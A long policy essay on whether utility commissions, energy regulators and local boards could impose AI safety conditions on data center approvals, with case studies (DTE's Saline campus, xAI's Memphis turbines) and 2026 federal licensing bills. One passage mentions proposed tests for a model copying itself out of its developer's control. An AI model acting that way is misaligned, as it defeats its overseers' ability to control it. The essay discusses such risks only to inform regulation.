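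In March the commission refused to reopen the case. It found that Nessel and the other petitioners had no standing to ask for a rehearing and had not identified any error or new evidence that would justify one, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC goes big on batteries, approving six energy storage contracts* (2026). Part of this reasoning is circular, because opponents could not check the unredacted contracts for errors without the hearing they were asking for. Nessel and the groups filed their main briefs in the Court of Appeals in August. She wants the court to cancel the approval and order a contested case, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026).

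The strongest evidence that the commission bent its own rules concerns collateral, the security a customer provides in case it cannot pay. Six weeks before the Saline vote, in a case about data center rates at Consumers Energy, Michigan's other large electric utility, the commission declined to treat a parent company's guarantee as generally acceptable and required cash or a bank's letter of credit instead. It then accepted such a guarantee at Saline. A bank has to honor a letter of credit even if the customer and its parent both go bankrupt, while a guarantee depends on the parent's finances. This is the groups' account, and the public cannot check whether the redacted pages give a good reason for the decision.

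The contested case over Google's contracts for Van Buren Township also ended in approval, and Nessel asked for a rehearing in November. She accused the commission of accepting weak terms "to yet again appease a utility they're supposed to keep in check", according to The Alpena News' *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE’s Google data center contracts* (2026). The dispute is again over aggregate costs, because DTE compares costs and benefits over the whole 20-year term. Nessel says the commission itself concedes that other customers will subsidize the campus from 2035 to 2038. After the hearing, she could name those years, whereas the year-by-year analysis for Saline is still secret.

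### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, started training models in Memphis, Tennessee, before it had most of its approvals. In June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that recruits employers, announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in a former Electrolux factory in the southwest of the city. The chamber then set up a team to help the company around the clock. Local officials had negotiated under non-disclosure agreements, and some city council members complained that they learned of the project when the public did.

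The city's utility could supply only about 50 megawatts that summer. It needed consent from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned company that generates most of the region's power, to supply more than 100. TVA's board, whose members the president appoints, approved 150 megawatts in November 2024. xAI had been training models there since July, partly on power from gas turbines it had brought in on trailers.

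xAI had no air permit for the turbines. The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, said it had no authority over mobile turbines that stayed in one place for less than 364 days. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines permanently. Three months later the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, published aerial photographs that showed 35. Mayor Paul Young, who supported the project, had said only 15 were running, but a thermal image showed heat coming from 33.

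Residents packed a public hearing in April. Many came from Boxtown and other mostly Black neighborhoods near the site, which already had heavy industry and high rates of asthma. They objected to the turbines' exhaust and to hearing about them so late. On July 2 the county granted the permit for 15 turbines.

xAI had released its Grok 3 model more than four months earlier. Outside estimates put its training well above the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and xAI did the work in Memphis. A safety condition in the county's air permit would have come too late for that model. Supporters of piggybacking count on developers needing permission before they turn on the chips. That depends on agencies enforcing their own requirements, and the health department had read its rules in a way that let the turbines run without a permit for about a year.

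xAI's next turbines went up a few miles away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its expanding operations around Memphis. Governor Tate Reeves announced the company's $20 billion investment in January 2026, and the state exempted its computing equipment from sales tax. In March, Mississippi's environmental permit board approved 41 permanent turbines despite local protests.

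The NAACP sued in April, alleging that xAI was running 27 turbines in Southaven without the permits that federal law requires. Earthjustice, the environmental law group representing the NAACP, estimates that the turbines could release more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'*. Although this estimate comes from one side in the lawsuit, it is nearly 50 times the figure for Saline's diesel generators. xAI denied wrongdoing and told the court that its facilities were essential to AI tools used by the US government, and that without the turbines its operations would have to "precipitously shut down".

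The Trump administration took xAI's side. It asked the court to let it join the NAACP's case as a plaintiff and then dismiss the suit, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. The Justice Department also argued that penalties or an order to stop the turbines could harm national security and the economy. Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that in October the department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the suit.

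Around the end of October, a judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI over data center pollution and rejected the company's argument that mobile turbines are exempt (Chen, 2026, *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*). The ruling doesn't decide whether xAI broke the law.

Every agency whose approval xAI needed for power or turbines either approved the request or decided that it had no authority to object. The setback came from a federal judge, whose life tenure does not depend on the governor, the chamber or the president.

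### Texas and the local boards that refused

In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused grid approvals for data centers in Texas, which had courted the industry for years. The pause is evidence that economic-development interests do not always win. Politics explains part of the decision. Voters were angry about electricity bills, and Abbott was up for re-election in November. In March the Texas Republican Party had already passed a resolution asking state agencies to require independent assessments of data center projects and to set standards for their water use, according to Heatmap.

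The pause shows that a state can stop connecting data centers when its governor wants it to. It is much weaker evidence that grid regulators are independent, because Abbott appoints the members of the commission that oversees the grid operator, ERCOT. Commissioners who depend on a governor can approve campuses faster or slower depending on how many the governor wants. A safety condition they enforced would last only as long as the governor supported it.

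Local boards are a better example of independence, because they have refused projects that governors and utilities wanted. Saline Township's board voted against a campus that Whitmer later supported. When the board settled the lawsuit, its attorney, Fred Lucas, told residents that the vote to settle was not about whether they wanted the data center, according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025). The board was choosing between a settlement with some protections, such as repairs to neighbors' wells if they ran dry, and what might happen if it lost in court. Its decision looks more like that of a small government that could not risk losing than like capture.

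In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer changed its plans to use much less water and stayed outside the city, on land Pima County had already agreed to sell. In December the state's elected utility commission approved the project's power contract.

The boards that refused were defending residents who worried about wells, farmland, noise and bills. Insurance Journal's *Michigan Regulators Approve State’s First Hyperscale Data Center* (2025) reports that Tim Bruneau, a Saline Township resident, warned of the Great Lakes running dry and the farmland disappearing. These are good reasons for a township to say no, but a developer can address them with a quieter building, a closed cooling system or a payment, none of which makes a model safer. The harm from a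 dangerous model would also fall mostly on people outside the township, who cannot vote there.

Some residents object to AI itself, as in Delhi Township, and Heatmap reports that polls show Americans particularly dislike data centers that serve AI. A board could consider that view in a rezoning vote. But nothing in these cases suggests that local opponents would distinguish a developer with a good safety plan from one with a bad one.

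### Whether the same officials would give way on AI safety

Critics of piggybacking infer that officials who give way on water, rates or pollution will also give way on AI safety. There is a good argument that they would do worse on AI safety. Utility commissions have a century of practice in protecting customers from unfair costs, and in Michigan the attorney general's office checks the commission's work and takes it to court. Air regulators have pollution limits set in tons. An AI safety condition would start with no established measure and no experienced outside challenger, and it would depend on test results and security plans that developers guard at least as closely as their power prices.

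None of these cases tests the inference directly, though, because no agency in them proposed an AI safety condition and then dropped it. The interests also differ. DTE had money at stake in every term of the Saline contracts, so it had a reason to resist strict terms, but it would gain nothing from keeping outside evaluators away from OpenAI's models. Whitmer might have been happy to announce a campus with a safety agreement, as long as the agreement didn't delay construction.

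The prospect of delay would probably bring governors and utilities into the dispute. Requiring developers to disclose their training plans, or to accept tests like those several developers already allow voluntarily, would cost very little compared with a $7 billion campus. A rule that could hold up the power supply for a year would threaten jobs, taxes and the utility's investment. If that is right, economic-development interests would tolerate the weakest conditions and fight the ones that could stop a dangerous training run.

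The Southaven lawsuit comes closest to a test, because the Justice Department cited AI's importance to the country as a reason to stop enforcing an environmental law. An agency that cut off a running campus over safety would face the same argument, and xAI's warning about a sudden shutdown would apply to any large site. The agency might have a better answer than the NAACP had, because it could argue that a dangerous model itself threatens national security. It would still be asking a president or a governor to give up a visible benefit now to prevent a harm that might never happen. A dedicated AI regulator would have to ask for the same thing, though it would not also be responsible for the local utility's sales.

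## Legal mandate, mission creep and public legitimacy

Officials who were ready to resist governors and utilities would still need legal power to act on AI safety. Critics also worry about mission creep, in which an agency expands into goals beyond the purpose its law gave it, because this could harm both the old goal and the new one. They also object that a township or a state would be deciding a question that affects people all over the world. A legislature could grant the legal power, but that would not make a utility commission good at both jobs or give people abroad a say in decisions about a campus in Michigan.

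### How far a "public interest" duty reaches

Fifty years ago, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that a regulator's duty to serve the public interest lets it pursue any goal that benefits the public. Many utility laws impose this duty, and using it to justify AI safety rules would rely on the same kind of argument, even though preventing an AI disaster would surely be in the public interest.

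In 1972 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and several other groups asked the Federal Power Commission, which FERC later replaced, to ban employment discrimination at the electricity and gas companies it regulated. Their proposed rule would have required affirmative action programs and let workers complain to the commission. The commission refused, saying its laws dealt with the economics of energy. When the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the commission's lawyer said it had considered whether "economic regulatory laws could be used as an enforcement strategy" and concluded that they could not, according to the Court's transcript.

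In *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that the Federal Power Commission could not ban discrimination. Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote the Court's opinion, accepted that Congress could have told the commission to fight discrimination and asked only whether it had. He wrote that the words "public interest" in a regulatory law are "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare" and take their meaning from the law's purposes. The main purpose of the power and gas laws was plentiful energy at reasonable prices, and nobody had shown him that Congress also had discrimination in mind. He pointed out that Congress had wanted workers to bargain collectively too, but nobody would suppose that it had therefore asked the commission to hear complaints about unfair labor practices.

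Stewart did leave the commission a narrow role. If a court orders a utility to give back pay to someone it illegally refused to hire, the utility pays twice for the same work. The commission has to keep the second payment out of customers' rates, because its job is to prevent unnecessary costs. But a court or the responsible agency must first have determined the amount. Justice Lewis Powell added that some of the costs the lower court had listed, such as the inefficiency of demoralized employees, were too speculative to use in setting rates.

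Under this reasoning, the case for regulating AI safety would be weaker than the case for regulating employment discrimination. The commission regulated the employers, which were utilities, while a company like OpenAI is only a utility's customer, or its customer's customer. The harm is also much harder to measure in dollars. If an AI system caused a loss and a court made a utility pay for it, FERC might keep that payment out of rates. But it probably couldn't deny transmission service to a data center campus because a model trained there might help someone make a biological weapon.

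A footnote in Stewart's opinion gives an example of a connection that could be enough. The Federal Communications Commission could regulate hiring at broadcasters because it had to ensure that their programs reflected the tastes and viewpoints of minority groups. An energy regulator could make a similar argument about some AI risks. Congress included cybersecurity in the definition of grid reliability in 2005, so a rule that kept AI agents away from the equipment controlling a campus's power draw would be clearly linked to the regulator's job, but testing a model's ability to answer questions about pathogens would not be.

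Dams are the usual counterexample. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent back a license for a dam on the Snake River because the commission had not properly considered whether anyone should build one there. ELR's *Udall v. Federal Power Comm'n*, a summary of the case, gives the test as whether the project would be in the public interest, which required the commission to explore all relevant issues, including wildlife. That is a much broader inquiry than Stewart allowed, but it rests on the same principle. The part of the law on dams mentions other beneficial uses of a river, such as recreation, but not the uses of computers.

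Federal courts have become stricter about agency power since then. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. A FERC rule that made access to the grid depend on the safety of a customer's AI models would be easy to challenge under both decisions.

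Federal agencies have to study the environmental effects of projects they approve, but that requirement may not extend to the risks of AI models. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an agency approving an 88-mile railway in Utah did not need to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage, since those were separate projects that the agency didn't regulate. An agency that approves a transmission line or a lease for a data center could make the same argument about the models trained there. The National Environmental Policy Act, which requires these reviews, also doesn't require agencies to prevent the harms they study.

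A regulator that requires a safety measure for one reason and justifies it with another risks losing in court. Horn's idea of a data center "kill switch" adopted on grounds of grid health comes close to this. The rule would be defensible if the grid needed the switch, as FERC's questions to PJM suggest it might. But if the records showed that officials wanted the switch for AI safety and found the grid argument afterward, a court could block the rule. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because it found the Commerce Department's stated reason contrived.

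### Cybersecurity in water-system inspections

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to give up its attempt to extend an existing inspection to a new danger, even though it had a far better legal argument than any energy regulator would have for governing AI safety.

Under federal drinking water rules, state inspectors visit most community water systems at least every three years. They check each system's source, treatment, pumps and operation, and the state must make the operator fix any significant deficiency they find. In March 2023, EPA sent the states a memorandum saying they also had to assess the security of the computers that control pumps, valves and chemical dosing, either during these visits or through an equivalent program. EPA reasoned that the rules already covered these computers because they covered a system's equipment and operation.

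Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued in April, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that EPA had created a new legal duty without first proposing it and taking public comments, as agencies must do for a new rule. They also pointed out that Congress had addressed the subject in 2018 by requiring water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including cyberattacks, and certify to EPA that they had done so. Congress had exempted smaller systems and given state inspectors no role. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and EPA withdrew it in October, so no court ruled on whether the agency's reading of the rules was right.

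About six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a device that regulated water pressure at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual control and nobody was hurt. EPA had been right about the danger, but that did not strengthen its legal position. The agency went back to enforcing the 2018 law, and in May 2024 it reported that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected were violating that law.

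EPA's mistake was partly procedural. It might have won with a formal rule, though that would have taken a year or more and the states would still have cited the 2018 law. A utility commission that used a guidance letter to add AI safety to its existing review of power contracts would face similar procedural and statutory objections. It also couldn't argue, as EPA could, that the new danger threatened what it was supposed to protect.

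### The emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, ran into trouble merely by surveying companies. It can legally require them to report their energy use. But under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency normally has to invite public comments on a survey twice, for 60 days and then for 30, and get approval from the White House budget office. The agency can skip the comment periods in an emergency.

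EIA estimated that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity, a wide range that reflected how little was known. In January 2024 it asked for emergency approval of a mandatory survey. It argued that the price of bitcoin had risen by about 50% in three months, which would encourage more mining just as cold weather was straining the grid. The budget office approved the request, and EIA began asking miners about their sites, monthly electricity use and machines.

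The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued on February 22. The next day a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed in showing there was no real emergency. EIA settled on March 1. It abandoned the survey, agreed to destroy the answers it had already received and promised a normal comment period for any new version.

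Even EIA's questions about electricity, its own subject, lasted only a month, which is discouraging for disclosure rules. But the judge objected to the shortcut rather than to the questions, and the agency could have asked them if it had been patient. Questions about AI safety would face an additional hurdle, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires the information to be necessary for the agency's own functions. A campus's power use clearly meets that test for EIA, but the safety plan for a training run almost certainly doesn't. The act binds only federal agencies, so a state commission that wanted to ask such questions would need to look to its own state's laws.

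### Goals that are hard to measure

Eric Biber, a legal scholar, gives a reason to expect that an energy regulator would neglect AI safety even if a legislature wrote it into the regulator's duties. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), he applies an idea from economics about employees who have several tasks. Staff time is limited, and the people who oversee an agency can reward only what they can see. When work on a hard-to-measure goal gets in the way of an easily measured one, the agency will systematically do too little of the hard-to-measure work, even if everyone involved sincerely believes in both goals.

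The US Forest Service is a common example. For decades it sold a great deal of timber. Congress could count those sales each year but had no similarly simple measure of the health of a forest's wildlife.

The public can see the results of a utility commission's work in electricity rates, the length of outages and the time new customers wait for a connection. The best possible result of an AI safety program is that nothing terrible happens, which is also what the public would see if there had never been any danger. A commission could measure its AI safety work by counting safety certificates, but this would reward it for issuing them quickly.

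Biber argues that agencies tend to neglect a secondary goal when it is both hard to measure and in conflict with their main goal. TSA's neglect of pipelines fits this pattern. An agency can still pursue a hard-to-measure goal well if it supports the main one, as with NERC's cybersecurity rules. For AI safety, the conflict depends on how long a rule would delay grid connections, so a commission would have more reason to neglect a strict requirement than a disclosure form.

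Pursuing a new goal can also damage an agency's work on its original one. After courts told FERC in several rulings to take greenhouse gases more seriously when approving gas pipelines, it adopted a policy in February 2022 on how it would do so. Senators and the gas industry were furious, and within five weeks FERC had downgraded the policy to a draft. Joe Manchin, who chaired the Senate committee in charge of FERC nominations, later refused to hold a hearing on a second term for its chairman, Richard Glick, who had to leave. FERC closed the proceeding in 2025. The policy had a respectable legal basis, but the political backlash hurt the whole agency, including its work on transmission.

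### FERC's new data center duties

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) has given FERC more of its ordinary work to do. The law runs to more than 400 pages and mostly speeds up federal approval of power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. The Senate passed it 62–33 in November 2026, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, and the House passed it 249–176 on December 1. President Trump signed it on December 3, as the White House announced in *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026).

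BAAJA also directs FERC to revise its transmission pricing so that data centers and other large computing facilities pay their share of the existing grid and the extra costs of serving them, according to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a transmission consultancy's paper based on the bill as introduced, estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers, $35 billion more than under current policy. The extra money would reduce what other customers pay. The bill also includes a "Ratepayer Protection Floor", a set of further protections that states could adopt.

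FERC also gets wider power to approve interstate transmission lines when state permitting stalls. *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* (McCarthy, 2026) focuses on how the commission will prioritize all this work. An agency with that much new work, most of it measurable in dollars and months, is a poor candidate for an extra duty on AI safety.

None of the duties in these accounts concerns the safety of AI models. Under Stewart's reasoning, a court looks for the purposes Congress had in mind, and Congress has now considered FERC and data centers together and chosen to protect other customers' bills. A data center company challenging a safety condition would cite that choice prominently.

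BAAJA also generally bars federal agencies from revoking, suspending or materially changing a project's permit once it is in effect, though Contractor lists exceptions for fraud, violations of law and immediate threats to health, safety or the environment. If a campus with a federal permit turned out to be training a dangerous model, the agency would have to argue that the threat was immediate, and an evaluator's report on what the model might do in the wrong hands could easily fail to show that. The act also narrows the scope of some environmental reviews and gives opponents only 150 days to bring certain lawsuits, which leaves less room to raise AI safety in those reviews and lawsuits.

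Regulators disagree even about who should set electricity rates. A bill from Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio would give FERC sole authority over retail rates for data centers above 50 megawatts. Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026) describes resistance from the state commissions' national association, whose director, Tony Clark, had already warned Congress about "a potential unprecedented assertion of federal jurisdiction" over how some large customers connect. The House preferred a bill that told states only to "consider" making loads above 100 megawatts pay their full costs, which passed 417–3 before Senate Democrats blocked it. Given how hard Congress has found it to agree on who should set rates, adding AI safety would start another dispute about jurisdiction.

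### Climate goals at utility commissions

Utility commissions have long argued about whether they may pursue goals beyond cheap and reliable power. Electricity generation and natural gas account for more than half of US greenhouse gas emissions, and state commissions have a great deal of control over which power plants utilities use. Yet many commissioners have been slow to consider the climate. Some legal scholars blame the traditional division between energy law, which deals with the economics of monopolies, and environmental law, which deals with pollution.

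Alison Gocke, in *Public Utility's Potential* (2024), rejects this explanation, mainly on the evidence of a forgotten episode in New York. In the 1940s the city had severe smoke from coal and fuels made from coal. The state's Public Service Commission worked with the utilities for about ten years to replace those fuels with natural gas, rather than relying on pollution limits. The commission argued New York's case before the federal regulators who controlled interstate gas, oversaw the conversion of millions of home appliances, and used its authority over rates and accounting to divide the cost between the utilities and their customers. These were ordinary powers over rates and service, which commissions still have.

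Gocke concludes that structural and political pressures explain commissions' reluctance to act on climate better than any legal limit does. She also criticizes *West Virginia v. EPA* and similar cases for treating climate regulation as an unbounded use of an agency's power. In her view, this reasoning repeats the false divide between energy and the environment.

If she is right, critics of piggybacking should be more careful about claiming that AI safety is outside a commission's mandate just because no commission has regulated it before. State commissions also answer to state law, which *NAACP v. FPC* doesn't control, and many state laws are broadly worded.

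But her example gives only limited support to the case for AI safety. New York's smoke came from fuels that people burned for energy, and the commission's remedy was to change what the utilities supplied. The AI equivalent would be a 1940s commission refusing gas to a factory because its products were dangerous, and Gocke's history includes no such case. Smoke was also visible, and officials could count converted stoves, so they did not face the measurement problem that worries Biber.

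Her political explanation also weakens the case for piggybacking. If commissions have had the power to act on climate change for decades and mostly haven't used it, winning the legal argument about AI safety would change little. Some legislatures have acted without waiting for their commissions. Massachusetts passed a law in 2021 that added greenhouse gas reductions and equity to its utility regulator's priorities, alongside safety, reliability and affordability. A state could add AI safety in the same way, which would settle the question of legal power but would not solve the problem Biber describes.

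### What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers and chose restrictions in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was a small town in North Dakota. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions and that 77% of voters rejected data center development. Most of these voters wanted to use land regulation against the AI industry, but it is unclear from these figures whether any of the measures concerned AI safety.

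The ballot measures on data centers apparently did not address AI safety. The most common measure, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. Others limited the size of facilities or the use of farmland, required voters' consent for large projects, changed local tax incentives or paused approvals, in some cases for 180 days. NPR's *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot measures* (Javaid, 2026) mentions size limits, public hearing requirements and complete bans. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026). Despite its headline, the article counts only about six places that voted specifically to ban construction.

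The earlier proposals look much the same. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* described five local measures in April. Janesville, Wisconsin, for example, was to vote on requiring voter approval for any project above $450 million on a former General Motors site. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution, which didn't qualify for the 2026 ballot, would have banned data centers above 25 megawatts. Neither these descriptions nor National Law Review's list of themes mentions AI safety. These are summaries, so a preamble could mention it, but no measure they describe depends on which models a company trains or how carefully it trains them.

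The caps also would not reliably stop a frontier training run. A 24-megawatt site with Blackwell chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months.

Some voters who opposed data centers were probably also expressing fear of AI, since a data center is the one part of the industry that their town controls. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the poll asked about both in one question, so it doesn't show how much of that response came from fear of AI and how much from anger about power bills. William Lawrence, who won a Michigan seat in the House, campaigned against local data centers and called for a pause on AI development. Jamil Davis, who organized voters in northern Florida, said that utility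 bills and data centers came up in almost every conversation, according to the Mother Jones article, first published by Capital B.

Local moratoria have the same limitation. A moratorium temporarily stops approvals, usually so that officials can write new zoning rules. Courts give local governments a fair amount of room to do this. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. But a town is expected to use the time for planning, after which it can adopt rules such as a noise limit or a minimum distance from houses. If it had paused approvals over AI safety, it would have no zoning rule to write. The sponsors of the federal Moratorium Act, by contrast, want Congress to pass an AI safety law during the pause.

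Like a national construction ban, the local restrictions may help companies that already have approvals. State laws often protect existing approvals from later rule changes, and National Law Review expects less new competition for existing sites and perhaps higher rents.

### Who should decide about a global risk

Residents have a strong claim to decide about noise, wells and farmland, because they live with the effects. They have a much weaker claim to decide whether the world should accept the risk of a powerful new model, because most of the people affected live elsewhere and a refusal may only move the training to another town.

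Supporters of local action can reasonably reply that the decision to start a dangerous training run is now made mostly by unelected executives of the company that wants to do it. A town meeting at least lets people object in public. If nobody else were going to question these decisions, scrutiny by an unrepresentative public would be better than none. But the argument is weaker because the November votes had nothing to do with the risk.

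Local governments have done better than this. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genes from different organisms. Many scientists feared that the work might create new diseases. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, to study the matter. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months, and in early 1977 it recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards, which the council made into a city ordinance.

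So ordinary people can judge a technical risk if they have time and access to experts who disagree. But Cambridge had advantages that a town hosting an AI data center would lack. The laboratories were in the city, so a leak would have reached its residents first. The federal government had just published safety guidelines for the research, which the board could build on. And the scientists wanted to work at Harvard and MIT, so they couldn't simply move to another county.

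A state has a better claim than a township to regulate AI safety. Its legislature represents millions of people, can hire experts and has general power to protect public safety. California used that power openly in SB 53, which regulates developers directly without involving the utility commission. A utility commission has only the powers its legislature gave it, so its view of AI risk has much less democratic authority, even if the governor appointed every member. People in other countries have no vote in California, but they would have none over a federal agency either.

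Congress could also bar states from regulating AI safety, as it did with nuclear safety. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. A utility sued, arguing that only federal regulators could decide whether a reactor was safe. In 1983 the Supreme Court agreed that a state could not block plants over radiation. But it upheld California's law because the state had given an economic reason, the unpredictable cost of storing waste, and the justices declined to examine whether that was the state's true motive.

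For now, states can regulate AI safety directly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is reworking a House bill on frontier models, and that her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. If a later Congress reserved AI safety for a federal body, a state could probably still refuse a data center campus because of its power or water use, as long as it gave that as its reason.

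## How a dedicated AI licensing authority would work

A licensing authority would have a statutory mandate to judge AI models, so it would not have to find that power in a law about electricity rates or land use. Congress has never created such an authority for AI, but several bills contain parts of one. They differ over which models need permission, who tests them, and what happens if the government misses its deadline.

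### Origins in 2023

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. The agency would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licenses of developers that did not meet safety standards. Altman also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for particular dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control.

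In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at AI companies, published a fuller plan in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly. Their plan began with safety standards and a requirement that developers register with regulators and report to them. Another option for enforcing the standards was to require licenses to release frontier models, and possibly to train them.

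Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the hearing with Altman, published a framework in September. Under it, an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed developers would have to manage risks, test models before release, control their data and report incidents. The body could also audit applicants. The senators' 2025 bill instead assigned evaluation to the Energy Department and left licensing to a later plan.

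A 2024 U.S. Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A 2025 New York State bill provides for license fees, an advisory council and formal hearings. Neither appears to have become law.

### Five federal proposals from 2026

In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a cabinet-level agency for AI. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, which calls the agency the Department of Artificial Intelligence.

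The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) and Mike Lawler (R-New York), would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their models before release, MeriTalk reports. The NSA gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Commerce Department would write the regulations.

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced a third bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model in an emergency, and would have private auditors check the largest developers. That same month, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems and would let the Department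 of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft on Capitol Hill, and Politico published it on October 16. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block a model.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of AI | Capability | Ban, pause on development, approval before deployment | In both houses since September |
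| American AI Security Act | Commerce writes rules, NSA reviews models | Release or substantial modification of a covered model | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | In House committees since November |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | More than 10²⁶ operations | Emergency orders against training, release or internal use | In House committees since July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Over $100 million of computing and $500 million of yearly revenue | Shutdown order after an incident | In the House since July |
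| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Size of the developer | Court order against an imminent risk | Not introduced; under revision |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a licensing scheme, and the American AI Security Act comes close to one, since developers generally could not release a covered model until the NSA had reviewed it. The FRONTIER Act licenses auditors but lets developers release models without permission. The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft would require no licenses and would let the government act only against a particular danger.

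None of these bills is close to passing. The FRONTIER Act has the broadest support, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress with new Democratic majorities. Crowell & Moring expects competing proposals there, including Senator Mark Warner's plan for model testing led by NIST and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's for an independent AI safety agency.

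### Which models need a license

A compute threshold is the simplest trigger, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run, so a developer could not stay under 10²⁶ operations by splitting the work into stages. But the Commerce official in charge could raise the threshold, not lower it. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model with half as much computation, the Act would not cover that model until Congress changed the law.

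The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars instead, covering systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at the going price of cloud computing. At the earlier assumption of $3 an hour for a Blackwell chip, that buys 33 million chip-hours, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the two thresholds are nearly equal today. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy a larger training run, and the bill would cover fewer models unless Homeland Security changed the definition in its annual update. The revenue test would also exclude a company that trained a powerful model but sold nothing.

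A licensing trigger based on capability is closest to what people fear, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. The trigger also has to be defined precisely. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders–Casar bill counts the ability to accelerate AI research among its signs of superintelligence. Developers already use their models for that work, so the bill, read literally, might ban existing products.

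An authority could use training compute to decide who has to apply, because a developer can calculate it in advance, and tests of the finished model to decide whether the developer may release it.

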